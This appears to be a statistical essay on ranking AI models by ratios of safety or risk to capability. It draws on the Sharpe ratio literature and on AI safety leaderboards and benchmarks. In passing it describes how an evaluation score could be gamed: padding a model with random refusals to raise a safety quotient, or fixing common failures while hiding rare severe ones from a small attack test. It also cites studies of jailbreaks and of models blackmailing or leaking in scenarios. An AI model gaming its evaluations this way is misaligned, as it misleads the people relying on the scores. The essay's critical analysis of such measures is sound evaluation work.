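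Resampling can do the same for ratios. Each round uses a random set of attacks and capability questions drawn from the originals, with repeats allowed, to recalculate every model's ratio and rank the models. After a few thousand rounds, each model's error range is the range of ranks that covers 95% of its results. A model with no successful attacks against it in a round can be given the best possible ratio, since only the order matters. With separate draws for Elm and Fir, Elm ranks ahead in about 73% of rounds, behind in 15% and level in 12%, so both would be reported as "1st or 2nd".

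Ranking models by a ratio with a small denominator also tends to put the luckiest one first. If ten models were as good as Fir, each with a capability score of 60 and a true attack success rate of 2%, each would have a true ratio of 30. If a tester ran 200 attacks on each, there would be a 61% chance that at least one model would be successfully attacked no more than once. The top model on the leaderboard would then have a measured ratio of 120 or more.

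## What the Sharpe ratio shows about dividing return by risk

Investors have compared funds by dividing return by risk for sixty years, and they have a good argument for doing so. The American economist William Sharpe introduced the measure in *Mutual Fund Performance* (1966) and returned to it in *The Sharpe Ratio* (1994). Sharpe's own list of *Articles and Papers* describes it as a "measure of return per unit of risk". In its usual form,

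Sharpe ratio = (average return − riskless return) / standard deviation of the excess return.

The riskless return is what an investor would earn on a completely safe investment, usually 90-day US Treasury bills, and the excess return is what a fund earns beyond that. The standard deviation of the excess return, also called its volatility, measures how much that return varies from one period to the next and is used as the measure of risk.

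Dividing by volatility without first subtracting the Treasury bill return can reverse a ranking. Suppose Treasury bills pay 4%. One fund returns 5% with a volatility of 2%, and another returns 12% with a volatility of 8%. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.5 and 1.0, but dividing the full returns by volatility would give 2.5 and 1.5. The Treasury bill return is a meaningful zero point because anyone can buy Treasury bills instead of the fund, whereas the zero of a capability index is arbitrary.

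### Why the steepest line is best for every investor

Say you put a share w of your money in a fund and the rest in Treasury bills. If the fund has an average excess return of μ and a volatility of σ, your mixture has an average excess return of wμ and a volatility of wσ, so its Sharpe ratio is still μ/σ. If you can also borrow at the riskless rate to invest more in the fund, w can be greater than 1. So each fund gives you a line of possible combinations of risk and return, and the Sharpe ratio is the slope of that line.

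*Risk-Adjusted Performance of Mutual Funds* (Simons, 1998) compares two funds. Fund X has an expected excess return of 12% and a volatility of 9%, for a Sharpe ratio of 1.33. Fund Y has an expected excess return of 6% and a volatility of 4%, for a ratio of 1.5. An investor with $1,000 who wants a 12% excess return can borrow another $1,000 and put all $2,000 into Fund Y, which gives her a volatility of 8% instead of Fund X's 9%. A more cautious investor can mix Fund Y with Treasury bills. Both do better with Fund Y whatever their appetite for risk, so they don't have to agree about how much return a unit of risk is worth.

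Simons stresses that the argument depends on mixing and borrowing. If the first investor can't borrow, she earns 6% from Fund Y and may reasonably prefer Fund X. The argument also assumes that she will hold only one risky fund. If the returns of X and Y were unrelated, the best mixture of the two would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0, higher than either fund alone, so Fund X would be worth holding despite its lower ratio.

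Because a fund can be scaled up or down, its Sharpe ratio can also be expressed as a percentage return. The Modigliani measure, or M-squared, multiplies a fund's Sharpe ratio by the volatility of a market index. Simons's hypothetical XYZ Fund has an excess return of 19.25% and a volatility of 11.36%. If the index has a volatility of 15%, M-squared is 19.25/11.36 × 15, or 25.42%. That is the excess return an investor would get by borrowing to invest enough in the fund to match the index's volatility. M-squared is easier to read than the Sharpe ratio, but it ranks funds in the same order and doesn't fix any of the ratio's faults.

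### Diluting a model with refusals

An AI system can be diluted in a similar way. Suppose a company sends a random share w of requests to a model and the rest to a program that refuses everything. The program does no work and no harm, so if the model has capability C and risk R, the combined system has average scores of wC and wR. The risk-to-capability ratio stays the same, as the Sharpe ratio does when an investor adds Treasury bills.

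Borrowing has no counterpart for models, because a company can't make a model 1.5 times as capable by sending it 150% of its requests. Suppose one model, Hazel, has a capability of 24 and a risk of 6, and another, Juniper, has a capability of 60 and a risk of 20. Their risk-to-capability ratios are 0.25 and 0.33, so Hazel has the better ratio. The table shows the most capability a buyer can get without exceeding a given average risk.

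| Highest acceptable risk | Hazel, with refusals if needed | Juniper, with refusals if needed | Best mixture of both models and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 24 | 30 | 34.3 |
| 20 | 24 | 60 | 60 |

Hazel is the better single choice only for buyers whose risk limit is below 8. With a limit of 10, a buyer should send about 71% of requests to Hazel and 29% to Juniper, and with a limit of 20, Juniper alone is best. If borrowing were possible, Hazel could be scaled up to a capability of 40 at a risk of 10, or 80 at a risk of 20, and would be the best choice in every row. So a risk-to-capability ratio can identify the best model for very cautious buyers, but other buyers need both scores.

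Even this partial argument assumes that the refusing program scores zero for capability, which it wouldn't on an index that gives points for not making up facts. It also assumes that the buyer cares about average risk per request. An attacker who gets a random refusal can try again. If an attack always works on the model and the company refuses half of all requests at random, the measured attack success rate is 50%, but five attempts will succeed at least once 97% of the time. A filter that refuses suspicious requests could do far better than any random mixture.

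Safety divided by capability fails even with dilution. Refusing a share of requests raises safety and lowers capability, so the quotient rises:

(100 − wR)/(wC) = 100/(wC) − R/C.

Claude Fable 5's quotient on F5's August 2026 board is 1.64. If both scores were simple averages over requests, making the model refuse half of all requests at random would raise its quotient to 3.31. Refusing a little over 70% would raise it above GPT-5.4 Mini's, the highest on the board, and refusing 90% would raise it to 16.7. Someone could therefore game the quotient without improving the model.

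The finance argument applies much better to incidents per completed task, because a company can usually run more copies of an agent. Say one agent completes 200 tasks a day with 4 incidents, and another completes 1,000 with 30. Five copies of the first agent would do the same work as the second with 20 incidents instead of 30. Running extra copies serves the same purpose as borrowing does for an investor. But this works only if the tasks are interchangeable, because extra copies don't help with a task that the first agent can't do.

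Simons's point about holding several funds also applies to AI. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against each of two models, and a company answers a request only if both models accept it. Then 1% of attacks get through if the models' failures are independent, but 10% do if the same attacks succeed against both. Neither model's ratio shows whether the two fail on the same attacks, so a model that looks mediocre by itself may be the best one to add to an existing system.

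### When the return is below the riskless option

When a fund does worse than Treasury bills, higher volatility improves its Sharpe ratio. A fund that returns 2 percentage points less than Treasury bills, with a volatility of 10%, has a ratio of −0.2. If the volatility doubles and the gap stays the same, the ratio rises to −0.1. The Spaulding Group, which publishes a journal on measuring investment performance, noted that many people knew about this but paid little attention to it while a bull market kept long-term excess returns positive.

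Israelsen (2005), in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio*, proposed changing the denominator. The corrected formula raises volatility to the power of the excess return divided by the absolute value of the excess return (CFA Institute, *Refining the Sharpe Ratio*, 2010). When the excess return is positive, that power is 1 and the ratio is unchanged. When the excess return is negative, the power is −1, so the formula multiplies by volatility instead of dividing by it. The two losing funds then score −20 and −40, and the less volatile fund ranks higher.

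The correction can also produce rankings that few investors would agree with. A fund that loses 1% with a volatility of 30% scores −30, which ranks it below a fund that loses 5% with a volatility of 5% and scores −25.

Akeda's *Another Interpretation of Negative Sharpe Ratio* defends the original formula even when the ratio is negative. The argument is based on the returns that investors could expect in advance at each level of risk. A riskier fund should normally lose more than a safer one when the market falls, so if both lose 2%, the riskier one has arguably done better than expected. This makes sense for judging a manager's skill after a bad year, but it's less helpful for choosing where to invest next, since an investor would presumably prefer to avoid extra volatility that brought no extra return.

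The problem has already turned up in an AI ranking. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested language models on forecasting real events and used a trading strategy to turn their forecasts into bets. The riskless option was not betting. The highest Sharpe ratio among the 23 models was −0.0131, for OpenAI's o3, so every model would have done better on average by not betting. GPT-5 came second at −0.0212 and GPT-4.1 thirteenth at −0.0707. If GPT-4.1 had had the same average loss but 3.4 times the volatility, it would have ranked above GPT-5.

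Ordinary benchmark percentages can't be negative, so dividing capability by risk usually avoids this fault. It can reappear when capability is measured in log-odds or as an ability estimate from item response theory, since both can be negative. For example, a model with an ability of −0.5 and a risk of 10 has a capability-to-risk ratio of −0.05, and doubling its risk raises the ratio to −0.025.

### When a better fund has a lower ratio

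Volatility rises with unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses, so a fund that never does worse than another, and sometimes does better, can still have a lower Sharpe ratio. Suppose one fund has an excess return of −1% or +3% each year, with equal odds. Its average is 1%, its standard deviation is 2%, and its ratio is 0.50. A second fund has the same returns, except that in a tenth of all years it earns 23% instead of 3%. Its average is 3%, but its standard deviation is 6.9%, so its ratio is only 0.43.

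*The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory* (2020) considers an investment that returns −1%, 1% or 2%, then raises only the best outcome, from 2% to 11%. With the paper's probabilities, the average return rises from 1% to 4%, but the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

*Safety Third* (2015) works out how large a windfall has to be to do this. A fund has an average return of 0.1% and a volatility of 1%, so its ratio is 0.1. Adding a 1-in-10,000 chance of an extra 25% lowers the ratio to 0.0995. In this set-up, a rare bonus B can lower the ratio only if

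B/2 ≥ μ + σ²/μ,

which here means a bonus of at least 20.2%, or about 200 times the average return. For a fund with a ratio of 1, a bonus of only four times the average return can be enough. The better the fund, the smaller the windfall that can hurt its score.

This matters less for ordinary mutual funds, whose good and bad months are fairly symmetrical. Simons reports that Sharpe compared the volatility of 1,286 stock funds with their average shortfall, which counts only the months when a fund did worse than Treasury bills. The correlation was 0.932, so the more volatile funds tended to have larger shortfalls.

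Zhitlukhin (2018), in *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance*, fixes this fault with the monotone Sharpe ratio, which is the highest Sharpe ratio an investor can reach if allowed to disregard part of the return. For the fund that sometimes earns 23%, the best choice is to count those years as about 5.9%, which gives a monotone ratio of 0.53. Disregarding returns doesn't raise the first fund's ratio, which stays at 0.50, so the better fund now ranks higher.

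Capability divided by risk doesn't have this fault, because an attack success rate counts only failures. Safety divided by capability has a much worse version of it. The Sharpe ratio ranks the better fund lower only after an unusual windfall, whereas CASI divided by performance ranked the better model lower in all 28 pairs on F5's August board in which one model dominated the other.

The original fault also affects scores that divide a model's average result by its variability. There is good reason to consider variability, since models often do better or worse depending on how a question is worded. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a "Sharpe score" that adjusts a model's results for this variation. But a model that improves on one wording and stays the same on the others can become more variable, and a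 score that simply divides the average by the spread could then fall.

Sakai and colleagues also leave out the chance rate, the score a model could get without understanding anything, which is a test's closest equivalent to a riskless return. On JCoLA, where models judge whether Japanese sentences are grammatically acceptable, the chance rate is 83.9%, and none of the models beat it without extra training. A program that gave the same answer to every question, however the question was worded, would score 83.9% with no variability.

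Finance also offers a way to compare whole distributions of results without forming a ratio. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, called stochastic dominance. In its simplest form, one model dominates another if it is at least as likely to score above any given threshold, and more likely for some thresholds. An unusually high score can't count against a model in this comparison. A weaker form ranks more pairs of models by assuming only that the buyer prefers higher scores and dislikes risk. Nitsure and colleagues apply these tests to toxic answers and to answers that drift from the instructions, and check whether each difference could be due to chance. Some pairs will remain unranked, which is reasonable when the better choice depends on the buyer.

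### Raising the ratio by selling insurance

A fund manager can raise the Sharpe ratio without any skill at picking investments, usually by selling options that pay out only in extreme markets. For example, a fund can in effect sell crash insurance by selling put options, where it collects a fee now and promises to buy shares later at a fixed price far below today's. The fund usually keeps the fee and pays nothing, but it takes a huge loss in a crash.

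Suppose such a fund gains 1% over Treasury bills in 98% of months and loses 49% in the other 2%. Its average excess return is zero, so its true Sharpe ratio is also zero. But it has a 48% chance of going three years without a crash. If it does, and its monthly gains have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, it will report a monthly ratio of about 2, or almost 7 when annualized.

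*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the next year, buys those and bets against the others. With American data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never lost money in any year, and it gained an average of about 64% a year in a typical industry. Yet its Sharpe ratio was only about 2.5 in utilities, and 4.26 when all the industries were combined, because the size of the gain varied from year to year and the ratio treats that variation as risk.

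A long record doesn't fully solve the problem, because investors often pay more for insurance than it pays out on average. If a crash happens in 1% of months and the insurance is priced as if it happened in 3%, the seller earns an average of 2 cents a month for every dollar insured, with a standard deviation of about 10 cents. The seller's true Sharpe ratio is then 0.20 a month, or 0.70 a year, again without any skill.

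Goetzmann and colleagues derive the mix of options that gives the highest possible Sharpe ratio. The manager sells insurance against extreme falls and also sells the chance of extreme gains, which helps the ratio because large gains add volatility. A manager who can change course partway through maximizes the ratio by taking more risk after a poor start.

They also describe a real case from newspaper reports. Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, advertised an exceptionally high Sharpe ratio in 1998. It reportedly promised steady monthly profits unless the relevant stocks fell by more than 30%, and it seems to have relied partly on selling put options. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

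An AI developer could get a similar result by fixing a model's common, minor failures but not its rare, severe ones. A test of 200 attacks has an 82% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. If the test misses it, capability divided by attack success rate would make the model look excellent, however serious the failure. A severity-weighted score such as CASI gives more weight to severe failures, but only those the test finds.

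Some evidence suggests that averages already hide differences of this sort. *SHARP* (2026) gave eleven leading language models the same socially sensitive prompts and found that models with similar average risk could differ substantially in their worst results. It sampled only one answer to each prompt, so it may have missed rare failures.

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), again with Goetzmann and Spiegel, proposed a measure that is much harder to game in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. It gives each period's return a value, using a formula in which large losses count disproportionately, and then averages the values. With a monthly excess return of x and a chosen aversion to risk of ρ, the monthly version is roughly

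ln(average of (1 + x)^(1 − ρ)) / (1 − ρ).

With ρ = 3, the insurance-selling fund scores about −1.8% a month if crashes appear in its record as often as they actually happen. An investor with that attitude to risk should regard the fund as no better than a certain loss of 1.8% a month relative to Treasury bills. A windfall can only raise the score, so this measure also satisfies dominance.

"Manipulation-proof" means only that the measure is designed so managers with no special information can't expect to raise their scores by trading. The same fund still scores about +1% a month if three years pass without a crash. The investor also has to choose ρ. The Sharpe ratio avoided that choice because each person could mix the fund with Treasury bills.

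AI testers can borrow the general idea by assigning a value to each outcome and averaging those values, as the net benefit measure does in medicine. A catastrophic answer could then count as much as a thousand minor errors. But someone has to choose the values, and no formula can account for a severe failure that the test didn't trigger.

### Correlated results and lucky winners

The standard way to turn a monthly Sharpe ratio into a yearly one is to multiply it by the square root of 12. Simons's XYZ Fund has a monthly ratio of 0.49 and therefore a yearly ratio of 1.69. This works if each month's return is unrelated to the next, because average returns then grow in proportion to time and volatility grows in proportion to the square root of time.

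Hedge fund returns are often serially correlated, meaning that good months tend to follow good months. This can happen when a fund holds assets that rarely trade and its manager estimates their prices, which smooths the reported returns. If the correlation between neighbouring months were 0.3 and shrank geometrically over longer gaps, XYZ's yearly ratio would be 1.28 instead of 1.69. Among real hedge funds, serial correlation has inflated the yearly ratio by as much as 65%.

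Managers can also manipulate the ratio through their choice of period. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* warns that measuring returns over longer periods may improve it. Sharpe recommended using short periods, such as months, and then converting the result to a yearly figure.

Positive serial correlation also makes the error range wider than it seems, because twelve correlated months contain less information than twelve independent ones. Even without this correlation, XYZ's 95% range is roughly −0.4 to 3.8, since its record covers only twelve months.

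Attack prompts have the same weakness when many of them come from a few templates. Say a tester runs 200 attacks made from 10 templates, with 20 versions of each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The number of independent attacks is effectively

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42.

If 4 of the 200 succeed, the standard error of the 2% success rate rises from 1.0 to about 2.2 percentage points. The rate is then no longer distinguishable from zero, so Fieller's method gives a confidence interval for capability divided by risk that has no upper limit. A tester can avoid some of this problem by resampling whole templates instead of individual prompts.

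Picking the best result from many trials causes a different kind of error. Suppose an analyst tests 100 unrelated, worthless strategies on five years of monthly data. Each strategy's annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, and the best of the 100 will be around 1.1 on average. If the analyst publishes only that one, it looks like a real discovery, because a single worthless strategy would do that well less than 1% of the time.

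Bailey and López de Prado (2014) correct for this in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* by comparing the winner's ratio with the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce in the number of trials the analyst ran. They also adjust for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. In this example, the estimated probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds that benchmark is only about 50%. Harvey and Liu (2013) similarly calculate a "haircut", or reduction, to apply to a reported ratio. Both corrections require knowing the number of trials, which the seller of the strategy may not disclose.

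AI developers can make the same mistake when they try many versions of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and publish only the best score. The winning version may have scored highest by luck. Developers can report how many versions they tried. They can also run the winning version against a fresh set of attacks and publish only the second result, whereas investors may have to wait years for more data.

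## Estimating the tradeoff directly

A graph of safety against capability, which takes only a spreadsheet to make, can show the three things people try to learn from a ratio: whether safety falls as capability rises, how fast it falls, and whether risk grows in proportion.

1. Plot each model, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Look for curves, clusters and stray points before calculating anything.
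2. Fit the line safety = a + b × capability. Let the software estimate the intercept, a, instead of forcing the line through zero.
3. Read the slope, b, with its 95% interval. It estimates the marginal rate.
4. To test proportionality, fit risk instead of safety and check whether the interval for the intercept includes zero. You can also fit a line to the logarithms of both scores and check whether the interval for its slope includes one.

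The logarithmic version assumes that risk = k × capability^c, where c is the slope of the line relating log risk to log capability. Doubling capability then multiplies risk by 2^c, so risk grows in proportion to capability if c is 1 and faster than that if c is greater than 1. Both tests in step 4 need scores with true zeros, unlike the slope in step 3.

### Ten models from the August board

The line that best fits the ten models on F5 Labs' August 2026 board has a slope of 0.048. The standard error of that slope is

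s / √Σ(x − x̄)²,

where s is the typical vertical distance of a model from the line (3.07 points here) and the sum measures how widely the models' performance scores are spread (2,023). That gives a standard error of 0.068. With ten models, the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors either way, from −0.11 to +0.21.

The least and most capable models differ by 43.3 performance points. Over that range, the interval includes anything from a loss of about 5 CASI points to a gain of about 9, so we can't tell from these models whether safety rises or falls with capability. If the true slope were 0.048 and the scatter stayed the same, a study would need about 160 models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the slope from zero.

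The proportionality tests give clearer results:

| Score | Intercept (95% interval) | Slope in logarithms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CASI | 92.2 (85.8 to 98.5) | 0.016 (−0.04 to +0.07) |
| Risk (100 − CASI) | 7.8 (1.5 to 14.2) | −0.36 (−1.40 to +0.68) |
| If proportional | 0 | 1 |

Neither score is proportional to performance. Even at the top of the interval for risk, +0.68, doubling performance would raise risk by only 60%. So if we accept the zeros of both scales, the answer to F5 Labs' question about disproportionate risk is "no" for these ten models.

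Patterns found in only a few models often disappear when researchers test more. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety tests for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a tradeoff between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

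### Models that the top ten hides

A bigger problem with the August fit is that the board lists only the ten models with the highest CASI, but F5 Labs tested 55 models in July 2026.

Selecting models by their safety scores can hide a tradeoff. Suppose models with a performance of 20 have an average CASI of 70, and models with a performance of 60 have an average of 50, with scores in both groups normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If a leaderboard shows only models that score above 75, the listed models average about 81 and 78. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 3 because the few capable models that make the list are unusually safe. Selecting models by capability doesn't cause this bias if the relation is a straight line, so a buyer can leave out models that are too weak to be useful.

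F5 Labs names two of the hidden models in its July notes, GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.3. The July top ten have a slope of +0.16, but adding GLM-5.2, the strong model with weak defences, changes it to −0.09. Grok 4.3 has a CASI of 16.25. F5 Labs doesn't give its exact performance but says that the latest flagship models cluster between roughly 38% and 53%. If Grok is in that range, adding it too puts the slope between −0.14 and −0.46.

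Those figures aren't good estimates either, because F5 Labs presumably mentioned these two models for their poor security. An unbiased estimate of the slope would require scores for all 55 models. F5 has already calculated them, so publishing the full table would take little extra work.

### Error in the capability score

Random error in the safety scores widens the interval around the slope but doesn't bias it. Error in the capability scores flattens the slope, because some models appear further left or right on the graph than they should. On average,

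fitted slope = true slope × reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variance in capability scores that reflects real differences between models.

The performance scores on the August board have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a typical error were 5 points, the reliability would be 1 − 25/225, or 0.89, and the estimated slope would be 11% too flat. Among flagship models with scores from 38% to 53%, the same error could account for nearly all of the variation, and the estimated slope would be close to zero even if the real slope were not.

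Errors of that size do seem to occur. F5 lists Claude Sonnet 5's performance as 53.4% in July and 41.7% in August, while no other model listed in both months changed by more than 1.7 points. Using the July figure for this one entry would raise the August slope from 0.048 to 0.063, though that change is small compared with the width of the interval.

This kind of error can also make a proportional relation fail the intercept test. Suppose risk is exactly 0.2 times capability, the average capability is 40, and the capability test's reliability is 0.8. The fitted slope will be about 0.16 instead of 0.20. Since the line still passes through the averages (40 and 8), its intercept will be about 1.6 instead of zero. With enough models, a tester would wrongly conclude that risk grows less than proportionally with capability, when noise in the capability test caused the nonzero intercept.

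A tester who knows the reliability can divide the slope by it. Reliability can be estimated by splitting the capability questions into halves and checking how well the two sets of scores agree. Wang and colleagues did this for MMLU and GPQA and got reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97. This method measures only noise from the choice of questions, not whether a knowledge test is a good measure of what an agent can do.

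Running the capability tests yourself can also help. When Wang and colleagues replaced developers' published scores with their own, retesting every model under one procedure, MMLU's loading (how closely it follows the main pattern shared by all the scores) rose from 0.42 to 0.74.

### Comparing models from one developer

Developers differ in how much safety training they do, and this can create or hide a relation between safety and capability. On the August board, the four Claude models average 45.4 for performance and 96.9 for CASI, while the three OpenAI models average 26.6 and 91.5. This difference between companies raises the slope.

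Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores removes average differences between developers, and a line can then be fitted to what is left. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have more than one model on the board. Their combined slope is −0.04, with an interval of −0.13 to +0.06. The slope for all ten models is positive, but neither slope is distinguishable from zero.

The same subtraction works for other groupings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, the correlation between general ability and attack success rate was −0.47 before subtracting the averages for each model and each language, and −0.03 after. The adjusted correlation gives little evidence that better ability in a language makes a model harder to attack, although the unadjusted one suggests it does.

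Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, for six developers, using two safety tests. One measured how often a model avoided blackmailing people or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and the other measured resistance to jailbreaks. In the table, a positive correlation means that a developer's more capable models tended to be safer.

| Developer | Models | Capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks | Capability with jailbreak resistance |
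|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The averages, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 and +0.26, but the correlations differ widely between developers. These differences are weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have learned to make safety improve with capability and that Mistral hasn't. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a correlation of exactly −1.00 would appear by chance once in 24 tries, and the table has twelve correlations.

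The pattern can also change between generations of one model family. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53).

Comparing two models from the same family also gives a marginal rate. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 adds 0.71 capability points and lowers the safety average by 0.09, a loss of about 0.13 safety points per capability point. A customer deciding whether to upgrade can use this figure, but it may not apply to other pairs of models.

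Adjusting for the developer isn't always necessary. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found differences between families of open models that disappeared after adjusting for size and release date. Adjusting for the developer also removes the difference between companies, which is what a buyer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI cares about.

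Even when the fit uses all the models, its interval should account for model families, because four Claude models that share training methods provide less evidence than four unrelated models. A common solution is to resample whole developers instead of individual models, but the August board has only five developers, so the interval would still be rough.

### The frontier and the average

A fitted line describes the average model at each level of capability. That is useful for assessing the industry as a whole, but a buyer can choose from the Pareto frontier, where the tradeoff may be quite different.

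Adding GLM-5.2 to the July board turns the average slope negative but doesn't change the frontier, because Claude Sonnet 5 is both safer and more capable than GLM-5.2. If some developers release strong models with few safeguards, the average slope will show a tradeoff that buyers can avoid by choosing a model on the frontier.

Selecting the top ten by CASI also distorts the frontier less. Any model that dominates a listed model must have at least as high a CASI, so it would be on the list too. The models on the visible frontier are therefore also on the frontier of all models. The list could still leave out the far end of that frontier, where an unlisted model might have lower safety but higher performance than any listed model.

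The frontier's main weakness is that it depends on very few models. In August it was a single point, Claude Fable 5, so it had no slope. High scores are also partly luck, which tends to make a measured frontier look better than the real one. With a few hundred models, quantile regression is a good compromise. It can fit a line that 90% of the models fall below, so it describes the safer models at each level of capability without depending entirely on the best one.

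### Before-and-after tests

None of these comparisons shows that greater capability causes a change in safety. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers may have spent more on safety training. To identify a cause, a developer has to test a model before and after changing one thing about it.

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses this approach to define the "safety tax" on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score from before safety training to after. If the score stays level or rises, there is no tax.

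How much capability a model loses in safety training can depend heavily on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model s1.1-7B started with an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of refusals made it safer but cut its accuracy to 18.5%. The paper's own method, using the same refusals, reduced accuracy only to 48.7%, with similar or better safety. A leaderboard that showed only the first version would make it look as though this model had to lose much of its accuracy to become safer, when most of the loss came from the training method.

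Researchers can also test for a tradeoff in the other direction, by changing capability and measuring the effect on safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studied reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. This training improved reasoning without making the models less safe.

A before-and-after test can also find an effect that comparing different models misses. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refuse sensitive questions about a country's culture than harmless ones. Across 17 models, the correlation between this gap and model size was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero. But in OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, two model families with published checkpoints, the gap grew at each stage of training.

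Published checkpoints sometimes differ in more than one way. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared branches of OLMo 3 but noted that they differed in both training data and objectives, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The study also compared Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode on and off, which doesn't change the model's weights.

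A developer who retrains a model should ideally give a second copy the same amount of training on neutral data, since any extra training might change the scores. It also helps to repeat the training a few times with different random seeds. The result applies only to that model and that training method, so it can't replace a comparison of models across the market.

### *Safetywashing* and the general capability score

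*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to relate safety scores to capability across many models. Ren and colleagues worried that researchers might present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They began with a table of scores for 24 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and a separate table for 22 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Each table covered capability benchmarks such as MMLU, and the method had three steps:

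1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of capability benchmarks.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.

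The capability score accounted for just over 70% of the variation in both groups. Its correlation with the logarithm of the computing power used in training was 0.96, so it was close to a measure of scale.

The safety benchmarks varied widely in their correlation with capability. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.83 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 0.80 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. It was −0.73 for avoiding sycophancy, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. For resistance to prompt injection, which is part of what CASI measures, it was only −0.17.

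Training changed some of these relations. The correlation for refusing to help with cyberattacks was −0.25 among base models and +0.55 among chat models, so a single slope for both groups would have described neither.

Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers focus on safety benchmarks that have a low correlation with capability, since greater scale probably won't solve the problems those benchmarks measure. They also wanted new safety benchmarks to report this correlation. Some now do, such as *PropensityBench* (2025), which reports about 0.10.

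The rank correlation between safety and capability scores is a useful check on whether a safety test measures anything new, but it doesn't measure a tradeoff. It could be 1 whether safety rose from 90 to 91 as models improved or from 20 to 95. Someone deciding how much safety to give up for a gain in capability needs the slope of safety against capability.

Some of the correlations also follow almost directly from how the test works. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model gets a better safety score the fewer questions it answers correctly. The correlation for its biology questions was −0.87 among chat models, and a general knowledge test scored the same way would give a similar one.

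Later work suggests that a single capability score may combine several abilities. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores on a newer set of benchmarks, but noted that this could reflect either one underlying ability or several that have improved together over time. If there are several, safety could be related to coding, for example, but not to general knowledge, and the combined score would hide the difference.

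*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same kind of safety, although the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

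Desai and colleagues also found that sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. A multiple-choice safety test may therefore correlate with MMLU partly because both are multiple-choice. Before interpreting a slope, a tester should check that it doesn't depend on the two tests having the same format.

### Safety and feasibility in robot planning

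Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, come closer to measuring a marginal rate. They gave 23 models 1,044 planning tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. A program checked each plan against two definitions:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks on which the plan reaches the goal.
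- Safety (S) is the share on which the plan reaches the goal without triggering a danger.

Leaving the knife on the table is feasible but unsafe, while putting it in a drawer is both feasible and safe.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a line for each score against the logarithm of model size, using the 18 open models. Feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points and safety by 12.0 for each tenfold increase in size. Dividing the safety slope by the feasibility slope gives 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.55. They conclude that safety improves at roughly half the rate of feasibility, and note that the interval excludes 1.

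Dividing two slopes is much better than dividing two totals, because slopes don't require the scores to have true zeros, and here both scores are percentages of the same tasks. The problem is that the safety score already includes feasibility, since an infeasible plan can't count as safe.

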